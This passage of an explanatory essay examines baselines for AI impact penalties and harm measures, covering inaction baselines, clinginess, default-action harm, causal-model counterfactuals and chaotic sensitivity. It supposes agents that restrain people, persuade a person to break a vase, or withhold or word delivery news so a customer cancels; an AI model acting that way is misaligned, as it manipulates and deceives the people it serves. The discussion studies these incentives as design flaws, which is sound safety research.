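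*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly recommends that proper measurement in business software include checks on the final state, to confirm that nothing changed except what the task required. In a working office, colleagues edit the same records while the agent runs, sometimes because the agent didn't. An evaluator who finds an unrequested change still has to work out whether it would have happened anyway.

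## When is doing nothing the wrong comparison?

Both inaction baselines work best when an agent can safely do nothing. A cleaning robot can safely stand still in the middle of a room, but a car travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h soon crashes if nobody steers it.

### The car on the motorway

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, we compare a car that keeps to its lane with one whose driver lets go of the wheel, drifts sideways and hits a lorry. Ordinary driving then has an enormous impact, because at every moment it prevents a crash. By the same reasoning, other drivers on the road have a huge impact on us by staying awake. But a driver who lets go of the wheel has no impact, since he does what the baseline driver does.

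A penalty based on comparison with doing nothing fails whether it counts all changes or only losses. If it counts gains as well as losses, the car is penalized for avoiding the crash, and if the penalty is scaled high enough, the car scores better by crashing. If it counts only losses, the car isn't penalized for steering away, but it also isn't penalized for causing lesser damage, such as scraping a door that the crash would have crushed.

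The inaction baseline for the whole episode compares the car with one that never left the garage. The impact of normal driving is then everything the journey changes, such as a passenger getting to work and one more car in the queue. This comparison helps someone decide whether to make the journey, but it doesn't help an investigator determine whether a lane change caused a collision, because a car in the garage would have avoided the collision however well the real one was driving. If we imagine every other driver at home too, the baseline is an empty road, and we would have to say that other people's driving constantly affects us by keeping us from doing 120 miles an hour.

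This baseline also depends on when the episode starts. In reinforcement learning the designer sets the start, but there is no obvious equivalent in a human driver's life. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car that takes over from a human driver is already moving when its episode starts, so doing nothing from the start can also end in a crash. They think designers need a safe baseline before they can use impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control, and they consider designing one an open problem.

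### Answering for other people

Drivers also react to each other. When one car brakes, the car behind it brakes too, and we have to decide whether the second driver's braking is part of the first car's impact.

Suppose an agent pushes a vase to the left, and a man called Hugh then decides to break it. If the agent's impact is everything that would not have happened without the agent, it includes the broken vase. The agent then has a reason to control what Hugh does. Researchers call this clinginess. In the extreme case, the agent takes precautions everywhere its influence might reach, and the surest precaution is to stop people from acting.

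One way to avoid clinginess is to simulate Hugh as if he had seen the agent carry out its plan, both in the run where the agent acts and in the run where it does nothing. His reactions then appear in both runs and cancel out. But this fails if Hugh can only break the vase after the agent has moved it. The vase then survives in the run where the agent does nothing, so the agent is again held responsible for the breakage.

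A more complex version compares the runs one step at a time. It counts an effect only if the effect depends on the agent's latest step and happens in the end. Because of the second condition, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and then catches it is not counted as breaking the vase. The number of simulations grows with the number of steps, but not with the number of people.

If this succeeds in excluding Hugh's choices, it creates the opposite problem. An agent that is never held responsible for what Hugh does has a reason to act through him, for example by persuading him to break the vase.

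The scheduling assistant faces the same trade-off if it has to tell a customer that her parcel will be late. If her reaction counts as the assistant's impact, the assistant has a reason to withhold the news so that she doesn't cancel. If her reaction doesn't count, and the assistant would benefit from having one fewer order, it can word the message to make her cancel.

Counting people's reactions as part of the agent's impact need not lead it to restrain them. Preventing people from acting is itself a very large change, so the agent might do better to influence them as little as possible. But counting that change requires a baseline in which people carry on as they otherwise would have, and this can bring back offsetting. For example, if an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everyone, nobody is alive afterwards in the baseline. Everything people go on to do is then a deviation,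 which the agent has a reason to undo.

Another reply is that the real trade-off is between offsetting and manipulation. The stepwise baseline removes the reason to offset, but it lets the agent get people to act for it without penalty, because by the time they respond, its influence on them is already part of both the baseline and the actual history. Starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode penalizes that influence but gives the agent a reason to offset. Combining the two might avoid both problems, but this is only a suggestion so far.

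Manipulation is also hard to define. An agent might force Hugh at gunpoint to break the vase, or do something harmless after which he breaks it for reasons of his own. In both cases the vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, so comparing outcomes can't distinguish the two cases. Someone has to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Safe policies, expectations and delegation

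We can compare the agent with one that follows a policy known to be safe, instead of one that does nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes such a policy for self-driving cars. In a difficult situation, the car alerts the driver and gives him ten seconds to take control. If he doesn't, it flashes its emergency lights, slows down and stops.

A controlled stop is a much better baseline than letting go of the wheel, because it differs from normal driving only in cutting the journey short. But a policy is safe only in situations its designers allowed for. In one example from Beckers and his co-authors, the car is eight seconds away from hitting a stationary vehicle, so it will crash if it waits ten seconds for the driver. Lindner and colleagues add that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

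We could instead compare what the agent does with what people expected it to do. This gives the intuitive answer on the motorway. Everyone expects other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls asleep and causes an accident has a large one. This baseline often agrees with the stepwise baseline. For example, we don't usually expect a particular stranger to steal our wallet, so the theft has an impact under both baselines.

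But this baseline is still a counterfactual, because we have to work out what would have happened if events had gone as expected. We also need a lot of information from people, whose expectations may not be well defined. Someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may feel that they should have seen it coming. People's expectations may also differ. In the van example, the shopkeeper expected her delivery at 9:00, but the firm may have expected the assistant to fit in urgent orders. Expectations can also excuse bad conduct. If everyone expects a certain driver to tailgate, his tailgating counts as having no impact. The baseline is more useful for explaining what people call impact than for penalizing an agent, and it was originally defended only for that first purpose.

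A third option, which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021, is to compare the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. The idea is that an AI system should not make things worse than if the user had handled them alone, judged by what the user believes. A user with such a system can expect to do at least as well by running it as by continuing to look for a better design.

In the van example, this baseline is the dispatcher's 9:45 delivery, because she knows the decision is hers. But handing over a decision takes time, and the driver eight seconds from a crash doesn't have enough. And because the user's beliefs set the standard, a system can meet it and still cause damage the user didn't foresee.

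Marklund and colleagues also consider an agent that acts at random, but reject it as a baseline because its effects vary too much between environments. Random actions would change very little in the building game Minecraft, but on a motorway they would probably be as bad as letting go of the wheel.

### Harm compared with a default action

Definitions of harm usually let the user choose the comparison. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action, which may be doing nothing but doesn't have to be. Suppose an agent took action $a$ in circumstances $x$, with outcome $y$. The harm to a person is

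$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}.$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome it would have led to, and $U$ is the person's utility, or how good an outcome is for them. The harm $h$ is the person's expected shortfall in utility compared with the default. It does not count cases in which the default would have been worse for them. To predict harm before acting, we average $h$ over the possible outcomes.

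"Counterfactual Harm" uses as its main example a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both give a survival rate of 80%, but their harm differs. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its harm compared with no treatment is zero. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.1.

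Both treatments raise survival by 0.3, and Richens and colleagues prove that this gain always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For treatment 1 that is $0.3 - 0$, and for treatment 2 it is $0.4 - 0.1$. An agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between the treatments. If we subtract $\lambda h$ from its utility, for any positive $\lambda$, it prefers treatment 1.

These figures depend on the default. Their model treats a patient's robustness to the disease, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 as independent, which also lets us work out the harm compared with other defaults:

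| Action taken | Harm if the default is no treatment | Harm if the default is treatment 1 | Harm if the default is treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

Every action has zero harm compared with itself, and every action is harmful compared with at least one of the others.

The default also determines which choices count as cautious. In another example, Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, make a trade that adds a certain \$10, or cancel the investment and give her back the \$80. An agent that penalizes variance either scales the investment or cancels it, and never makes the trade, whatever weight it gives the penalty. But the trade can't harm Alice compared with leaving her investment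 alone, because it always leaves her \$10 better off. Cancelling has an expected harm of about \$51, because the investment would often have returned more than \$80. An agent that penalizes harm never cancels, and it makes the trade once $\lambda$, the weight it gives harm, is above about 12.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also defines harm against a default decision, but calculates it from the agent's own model of the world, so the result is the harm the agent believes its decision would cause. If that model is wrong, the agent may expect to cause no harm and still cause some. Even evaluators who know exactly what the agent believes will calculate different amounts of harm if they choose different defaults.

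### A default action or a default utility?

Beckers and colleagues object that the definition can never count the default action as harmful. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the obvious default is to follow clinical guidelines, which the doctor did, so the harm under this definition is zero.

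Another option is to compare the outcome with a default utility instead of with doing nothing. An action then harms someone if it leaves them below the default utility and causes this outcome in place of a better one. This definition is meant to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, he hasn't harmed Robin, who had no reason to expect any. But if Robin is his long-serving caddy and gets new clubs every season, the default is higher and Batman has harmed him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips.

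*Quantifying Harm* (2022) measures harm numerically. For each better outcome that the action prevented, it takes the utility of that outcome or the default utility, whichever is lower, and subtracts the utility of what actually happened. The harm is the largest of these differences. Where the customary tip is 20%, the paper sets the default utility at 0.2. If utility is the tip as a share of the bill, a diner who leaves no tip causes a harm of 0.2, even if he could have tipped 50%.

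Richens and colleagues reply that their default is only a point of comparison, and that an action is trivially no more harmful than itself. To find out whether the medicine harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment, whatever the guidelines required. This answers the allergy case, but it also means that the default action doesn't have to be the proper thing to do.

They also give counterexamples to the default utility. In one, Bob has a dollar, Alice steals some of it, and Eve then gives him the same amount. If the default utility is one dollar, Bob ends up no worse off than the default, so the theft doesn't count as harm. To count it in full, we would have to raise the default by the amount Alice stole.

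In another case, Eve robs Bob, but she wouldn't have dared to if Alice had given him her golf clubs. A single default for Bob's outcome has to be high enough for the robbery to count as harm, but then Alice also counts as harming Bob by keeping her clubs. With default actions, we can set separate defaults for Alice and Eve.

Another problem with the numerical version is that it counts even treatment 1 as harmful. It considers every alternative action, and some of the patients who die would have lived with treatment 2. Richens and colleagues point out that doctors normally measure a medicine's harms by comparing it with a placebo instead.

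The default action seems better for measuring what an AI system did, because we can vary it for one agent without changing the standard for everyone else. The default utility better expresses what someone was entitled to. Neither approach determines which default to use. Beckers and colleagues say they have no general recipe for choosing one, and Richens and colleagues leave the decision to the person asking.

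The amount of harm attributed to an AI system can depend on which action is chosen as the default. Suppose a car eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle drives into the safety fence instead, injuring its passenger, Bob. Beckers and colleagues give this outcome a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for hitting the vehicle and 1 for no injury. The manufacturer says that the only alternative was to do nothing. If doing nothing is the default, Bob's harm is zero. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the vehicle. If he is right and alerting him is the default, his harm is 0.5.

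Under the default-utility definition, with no injury as the default, the car harmed Bob on either account. But Beckers and colleagues also define strict harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. The car strictly harmed Bob on his account but not on the manufacturer's. They don't try to settle the dispute, which is partly about how well Bob drives and partly about which options the car should have had.

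### Does a baseline describe or prescribe?

Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline as what happens by default, not what should happen. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input about each environment, which impact measures are designed to avoid. On this view, if someone dies while an agent stands idle, the death is not part of the agent's impact, just as it wouldn't be if nobody had deployed the agent. Saying that the idle agent "killed" the person assumes that the agent was responsible.

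Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its surroundings nor itself. Choosing that baseline already involves a normative judgment, which is hard to avoid on the motorway.

Norms are more obviously involved when people have duties. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who fails to give treatment 1, which the guidelines require, and a passing bystander who doesn't give it either. The natural default is treatment 1 for the doctor and no treatment for the bystander, so by the table above, the doctor's expected harm is 0.30 and the bystander's is zero. The patient goes untreated and has the same chance of dying in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the doctor's duty.

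Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about an AI system that reads brain scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital says using the system is the best policy and only outcomes possible under that policy should count. Both sides can agree on what would have happened in each case and still disagree about whether the system harmed the patient.

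Krakovna and colleagues are right that a baseline can be purely descriptive once someone has chosen the antecedent. For a robot in a room with a vase, that choice may be uncontroversial. But an agent that drives a car or looks after patients has duties, and if its default is to do nothing, neglecting those duties doesn't count as harm.

Marklund and colleagues keep description and values apart. Their no-agent baseline becomes a standard only once they value it with a separate reward function, which expresses what the designer wants. To say how bad it is to fall below that standard, they add a second reference point, the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$. This is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a Minecraft world with its blocks placed at random. If $V^{\emptyset}$ is the value without the agent, performance $V$ is catastrophic to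 degree $\eta$, between 0 and 1, when

$$V \leq \eta V^{\perp} + (1 - \eta) V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the toy grid, $V^{\emptyset}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the value people would otherwise have had.

This standard depends on how well people would manage without the agent. Suppose the delivery firm uses its assistant for several years, and the dispatcher forgets how to plan routes. If the firm then considers deploying a new version, it would do worse without an assistant than it used to. The new version could plan worse routes than the dispatcher once did and still count as beneficial.

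## Can a causal model replace the similarity ordering?

Even when people agree on which alternative to compare an AI system with, they still have to work out what would have followed from it. Lewis would do this by ranking histories. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that states no ranking. It uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a background term. The background terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as weather or chance. As Oberst and Sontag (2019) write in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, each equation has the form

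$$X_i = f_i(\text{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\text{PA}_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents") and $U_i$ is its background term, which is independent of the others.

In a small model of the delivery, the assistant moves the van if it is online and an urgent order comes in. If it is offline, the dispatcher moves the van instead. On a clear road, the van reaches the shop at 9:55 on the assistant's plan, at 9:40 on the dispatcher's and at 8:55 on the old timetable. Traffic then adds some number of minutes. Pearl's method has three steps:

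1. **Abduction.** Infer the background terms from what happened. There was an urgent order, and the van arrived at 10:00 on a plan that takes until 9:55, so traffic added five minutes.
2. **Action.** Set a variable by force and drop the equation that normally determines it. Here we set the assistant to "offline". Pearl calls this an intervention.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything else from the remaining equations and the inferred background terms. The dispatcher moves the van, and it arrives at 9:45.

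This procedure avoids several of the problems with similarity orderings. If we force Nixon to press the button, the wire still works, because the intervention doesn't change the wire's equation or background term. The procedure also prevents backtracking. Forcing the assistant to leave the van alone cuts the link between the urgent order and the assistant's decision, so the order is still there.

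The causal model also gives the right answer in the alarm example. The agent's action would have set off the alarm with or without the fault, so hearing the alarm is no evidence for or against the fault. Without the action, the alarm would have sounded with probability 0.001, however long the alarm lasted. If the fault had a probability of 0.4, the answer would be 0.4, a probability that the strict priority ordering discarded.

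The linguist Angelika Kratzer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complained that the similarity theory "stays vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp". A causal model is at least definite, and people can test many of its equations. For example, the delivery firm could take the assistant offline on some mornings and see what the dispatcher does.

The firm still has to choose which variable to set, because setting the assistant's instruction to "none" while the assistant stays online gives the 9:00 delivery again. The firm also has to choose a value for that variable. Most interventionist accounts handle only simple antecedents, so "the assistant did something else" isn't yet an intervention.

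Philosophers also dispute what the equations mean. An equation such as "The van arrives at 9:40 on a clear road if the dispatcher moves it" already looks like a counterfactual, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain counterfactuals in other terms. But a firm that has tested the equation can use it anyway.

### How far interventions and similarity agree

A causal model can supply a similarity ordering. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025), Galles and Pearl count the local interventions needed to turn one history into another, and treat a history as closer if it needs fewer. Each intervention plays the role of one of Lewis's small miracles. Getting from the actual morning to the 9:45 delivery takes one intervention, which switches the assistant off. A 9:00 delivery with the assistant off takes a second, which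 makes the dispatcher ignore the order, so that history is less close to the actual one.

The two approaches also share much of their logic. Write $Y_x(u)$ for the value that $Y$ takes when the background is $u$ and we force $X$ to be $x$. Two axioms do most of the work:

$$\text{Effectiveness:} \quad X_{xw}(u) = x$$

$$\text{Composition:} \quad W_x(u) = w \;\Rightarrow\; Y_{xw}(u) = Y_x(u)$$

Effectiveness requires that a variable take the value we force on it. Composition requires that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. For example, if switching the assistant off already leads the dispatcher to move the van, also forcing her to move it doesn't change when the van arrives.

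A third axiom, reversibility, rules out the multiple solutions that feedback loops can create. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) credits Galles and Pearl with proving that all causal models obey these three axioms, and Halpern with proving that the axioms are complete, meaning no more are needed. For models without loops, reversibility follows from composition. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) notes that the completeness result for such models assumes that each variable has finitely many values.

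Pearl concluded that for models without loops, causal models add no restrictions to Lewis's framework. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) objects that he and Galles never defined the matching class of similarity structures, but finds the two approaches equally expressive in the language Galles and Pearl used. Lewis's framework does not enforce reversibility, so the approaches can differ when there are loops. This difference matters less for a baseline, because we can usually remove a loop by assigning times to the variables. If the dispatcher and the driver react to each other, the dispatcher's message at 9:00 affects the driver's reply at 9:01, which affects the dispatcher's next message.

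Two people can accept all these axioms and still disagree about when the van would have arrived, because the axioms determine only which inferences are valid. The arrival time depends on the equations or the ordering.

Parreaux and colleagues connect interventions to their distance-based definition of cause by turning a causal model into a tree with one level for each variable. At each level, the system either follows the variable's equation or departs from it, and they label each departure "intervention". The actual history follows every equation, so its Hamming distance from another history is the number of interventions in that history. A but-for cause is a smallest set of variables whose values could have been changed to prevent the effect. If every variable has only two values, each but-for cause is also a cause under the Hamming distance.

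With more values, the match can fail. Suppose the assistant can send the van over the bridge, through the tunnel or along the coast, and only the tunnel would get it there on time. If the assistant chooses the bridge, that choice is a but-for cause of the delay, because choosing the tunnel would have prevented it. But the tunnel and the coast are equally close to the actual history under the Hamming distance, and the van would still be late by the coast, so the choice isn't a cause under the distance-based definition. Parreaux and colleagues trace the difference to Stalnaker and Lewis, whose test requires the outcome to hold in all the closest histories. A designer can avoid the disagreement by naming the alternative route in advance.

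### One late van and two probabilities

The background terms have been easy to infer so far, but chance makes this harder. In Kment's sealed box, device B picked ticket 17, and we ask who would have won if the signal had gone to device C. If each device has its own background term, B's draw gives no information about C's, and ticket 17 has only its ordinary chance of winning. If the modeller uses one term for both draws, the model can imply that ticket 17 would still have won. Both models give every ticket the same chance of winning before the draw.

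The same choice can change an agent's responsibility for a bad outcome. Suppose an agent with no information about that day's roads sends a van over the bridge, where it is late with probability 0.6. Under the no-op, the van would have gone through the tunnel, where it is late with probability 0.5. If the van is late, how likely is it that it would also have been late in the tunnel?

Let $q$ be the probability that the roads are such that the van would be late by either route. Since we know that it was late by the bridge, the answer is

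$$P(\text{late by tunnel} \mid \text{late by bridge}) = \frac{q}{0.6}.$$

The van can't be late by both routes more often than it is late by the tunnel, so $q \leq 0.5$. The probability that at least one route makes it late is $0.6 + 0.5 - q$, which can't exceed 1, so $q \geq 0.1$. Therefore

$$\frac{1}{6} \;\leq\; P(\text{late by tunnel} \mid \text{late by bridge}) \;\leq\; \frac{5}{6}.$$

Both extremes are possible. In one town, snow usually slows both routes at once. In another, there is an accident every morning, usually on only one route.

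| Which routes make the van late | Snowy town | Town with accidents | Independent roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Only the bridge | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Only the tunnel | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Chance it would have been late anyway** | **5/6** | **1/6** | **1/2** |

A firm that chose the route at random each morning would find the van late 60% of the time by the bridge and 50% by the tunnel in all three towns. More mornings wouldn't help the firm tell the towns apart, because the van takes only one route each morning. The firm could learn more by recording the condition of both roads, but the ambiguity remains if there is still chance involved after it has recorded everything it can.

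A Markov decision process (MDP), the usual description of an agent's environment, would contain the 0.6 and the 0.5 but not $q$. Oberst and Sontag conclude that "simply knowing the MDP is insufficient" for counterfactuals about a particular case.

An impact penalty that compares only the two averages doesn't need $q$, since acting raises the chance of lateness by 0.1 in every town. An investigator does need $q$, and so does a designer using the counterfactual harm measure from Richens and colleagues. If a late delivery counts as a loss of 1, that measure would put the average harm of choosing the bridge anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, depending on $q$.

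Choosing $q$ is much like choosing a similarity ordering, although Oberst and Sontag don't put it this way. The two routes lead to different outcomes on 90% of mornings if $q = 0.1$, but on only 10% if $q = 0.5$, which is the lowest share the probabilities allow. Someone who assumes $q = 0.5$ is therefore assuming that the alternative history resembles the actual one as often as possible.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

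Epidemiologists often assume monotonicity. For the van, this means that if the bridge is worse on average, a van that would be late by the tunnel would also be late by the bridge. This assumption removes the "only the tunnel" row from the table, so $q = 0.5$ and the answer is 5/6. Monotonicity is often plausible, but data on the outcomes of each action can't confirm it.

It also covers only two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible next states. The system took one action and reached state 2, and we ask where another action would have led.

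| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alternative action | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A simulator could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give each state an interval as wide as its probability. If the intervals are in numerical order, state 2 occurs when the number is between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same number would lead to state 3, or to state 4 if the programmer puts state 4 before state 3. Both orderings give the correct probabilities for both actions, but state 3 is a strange counterfactual outcome, because the alternative action makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 just as likely as before.

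Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the actual action and $p'_i$ its probability under the alternative. If $i$ happened, then $j$ could have happened instead only if its probability grew by a larger factor:

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example, the factor is 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so the alternative action would have led to state 2 or state 4. With only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity.

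The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome $j$ its own random score $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, where $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome that occurs is the one with the highest total:

$$Y = \arg\max_j \,(\log p_j + g_j).$$

This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. To find the counterfactual outcome, we keep the scores and replace each $p_j$ with $p'_j$. Nobody observed the scores, so we draw many sets of them, discard the sets that don't produce the actual outcome, and use the rest. In the four-state example, the counterfactual outcome is state 2 with probability about 77% and state 4 with probability about 23%.

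For the van, let $D$ be the score for "on time" minus the score for "late". The van is late by the bridge when $D < \log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, and late by the tunnel when $D < 0$. So any scores that make it late by the tunnel also make it late by the bridge, and the answer is 5/6.

Oberst and Sontag justify the mechanism by its fit with causal intuition. They say that data alone can't distinguish it from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They knew of no other mechanism that satisfies stability for every discrete distribution, and they left open whether one exists.

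When only two actions are being compared, there is a simple one that keeps the actual outcome whenever the new probabilities allow and reassigns only what is left over. In the four-state example, it gives state 2 with certainty instead of with 77% probability, so people who agree on stability can still disagree about what would have happened.

The stability assumption can be wrong. Treatment 2 from the earlier medical example raises survival from 50% to 80% but kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. Someone who knew only the two survival rates and assumed stability would conclude that the treatment never kills such a patient, and would calculate its harm as zero instead of 0.1. The method can detect this harm only if the causal model includes the allergy.

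Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They generated 1,000 patient histories using a good treatment policy with full information, then hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. They trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the original on two standard evaluation methods but did much worse in the simulator. The average over counterfactual histories overestimated its performance just as much.

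But the counterfactual histories also gave a prediction for each patient. In 10% of the histories, the patient had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one of these cases with the glucose readings restored and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model wrongly predicted recovery because it had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when their other vital signs are normal. A doctor reviewing the case could have caught that error.

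### Replaying a language model

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Researchers have applied the Gumbel-max mechanism to these draws. They keep the random scores used to generate the original text, change the prompt or the model, and generate the text again.

If the software really drew its tokens this way and recorded the scores, the replay shows exactly what that software would have written. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scores may still preserve the wrong thing. In its example, an agent playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the agent is replayed meeting a lion in the jungle instead, keeping the scores makes it more likely to pick "2" again, but option 2 is now to face the lion.

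Pona and colleagues therefore keep the meaning of the action fixed instead of its token. They label each action with an abstraction, such as "cautious" or "courageous", and infer the background term for that label. They then work out the probability of each label in the new situation and choose an action to match. For example, an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to respond cautiously to the lion.

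One of their experiments altered the internal representations of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that its biographies of men would read like biographies of women. They asked how 250 biographies would have continued after this change. When they held token scores fixed, the most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases, compared with 4% when they held the profession fixed. In another experiment, they changed the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments, and the most likely emotion in the continuation changed in 32% of cases with the token method and 2% with theirs.

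Some of this improvement is built in, because the method conditions on the profession or emotion and the test measures whether that attribute stayed the same. There was no independent record of what the model would have written. The gap was smaller when another language model chose the categories, with rates of 54% and 27% for the Reddit prompts.

Choosing an abstraction also means choosing what counts as similar. Hiding from the bear was cautious, but it also meant staying put, so an abstraction based on movement could favour a different response to the lion than one based on caution.

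An agent's environment usually has no recorded scores to replay. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a 5G base station from an operator's written request and then reports on the network's performance. The operator wants to know what the report would have been if the request had been different. The method replays the language model's recorded scores. For the 5G network, it uses a neural network to infer the background conditions from measured performance, then runs the new configuration in a simplified simulator under those conditions.

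GPT-4 wrote 300 pairs of original and altered requests, and Llama 3 8B-Instruct acted as the agent. A more detailed simulator stood in for the real network. The researchers reran this simulator with the altered request and the same random seed to get the "true" counterfactual. They compared their method with submitting the altered request to the detailed simulator as a fresh run.

Over 100 test cases, the average error in the predicted data rate was 0.15 with their method and 0.28 with a fresh run. For delays, it was 0.35 and 0.52, respectively. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose their method's report as the closest to the true counterfactual in 92% of cases and the fresh run's report in the other 8%. So inferring the conditions from the original run helped more than having access to the detailed simulator.

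Farzaneh and colleagues can also generate a set of reports, with a statistical guarantee on how often the set contains an acceptable match. They set the stopping rule using half of the 300 pairs. The guarantee covers the accuracy of the method's predictions, but the reports are still matched to counterfactuals that share a random seed. The operator of a real network would have to assume which chance events stay the same, and could not rerun the same moment to check the result.

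Their agent also acts only once before it reports. An agent that works for hours reads the results of each action before choosing the next, so one changed command can alter everything it does afterwards.

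## What happens to the baseline when small changes grow?

The effects of a changed command can spread through a town as well as through an agent's later decisions. Suppose the scheduling assistant withholds one message, and a driver leaves the depot two seconds later. He misses a green light, and so do the drivers behind him. By evening, thousands of people have been in slightly different places at slightly different times, and a few months later the weather is different too.

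Small changes grow in chaotic systems. This is called sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is the best-known feature of such systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unstable cone tipping over. The cone's possible paths start close together but quickly diverge, because the cone collides with different molecules on each path.

The rate of growth matters more than the size of the first difference. Suppose two histories start a millionth of a metre apart. If the gap grows by another millionth every hour, it takes more than a century to reach one metre. If it doubles every hour instead, then after $t$ hours it is

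$$\delta_t = 10^{-6} \times 2^{t} \ \text{metres},$$

which passes a metre after 20 hours and a kilometre after 30. Even a single no-op is a much bigger change than a millionth of a metre. Given enough time, it can lead to a history that differs from the actual one almost everywhere.

Lewis's ordering can still rank such a history as closest, because it gives little or no weight to approximate match. But there are many such histories, because the message could have failed through a glitch in one circuit or another, or a microsecond earlier or later. If these departures are equally small, the histories tie, and each has different weather by the end of the year. The baseline is then an enormous set of histories that differ in most respects. If a designer picks one at random, the measured impact will mostly depend on which one was picked.

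Everything an AI does or doesn't do physically affects the whole future, which Armstrong and Levinstein call the fundamental challenge for low-impact AI. Most of those effects are unimportant. For example, it doesn't matter if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

Some effects of small changes do look important. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast decided the election, but they don't want to count it as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung an election that close. Cases like this are why they count only predictable changes.

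### Why the agent stops acting

Lindner and colleagues describe how, in a chaotic environment, anything the agent does leads to a state very different from the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline has the same problem, because one action is enough to start the growth. Every action therefore gets a large impact penalty, and unless $\lambda$ is small, the agent does best by doing nothing, which they call an inaction incentive. If the designer lowers $\lambda$ until the agent acts, the penalty may be too weak to prevent harm, because it doesn't distinguish harm from chaotic change.

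This problem can be severe, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Let $d$ be the number of features of the world that differ from the baseline, and suppose a task is worth 10 points. If the agent does the task carefully, a million features change, all through weather and traffic. If the agent does it carelessly, the same million features change and the agent also breaks 200 things, but it saves effort worth 0.01 points.

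The agent prefers the careful method to doing nothing only if $\lambda$ is below 0.00001, and to the careless method only if $\lambda$ is above 0.00005. No value of $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so the agent either does nothing or uses the careless method.

How much a penalty interferes with the agent's work depends on which actions set off the growth. Lindner and colleagues call an action typical if it is useful for many different tasks, as moving around is. If the environment is highly sensitive to typical actions, a penalty stops the agent from working normally. But if it is highly sensitive only to something like firing on-board weapons, even a strong penalty interferes little with the agent's work, because the agent rarely has a reason to fire them.

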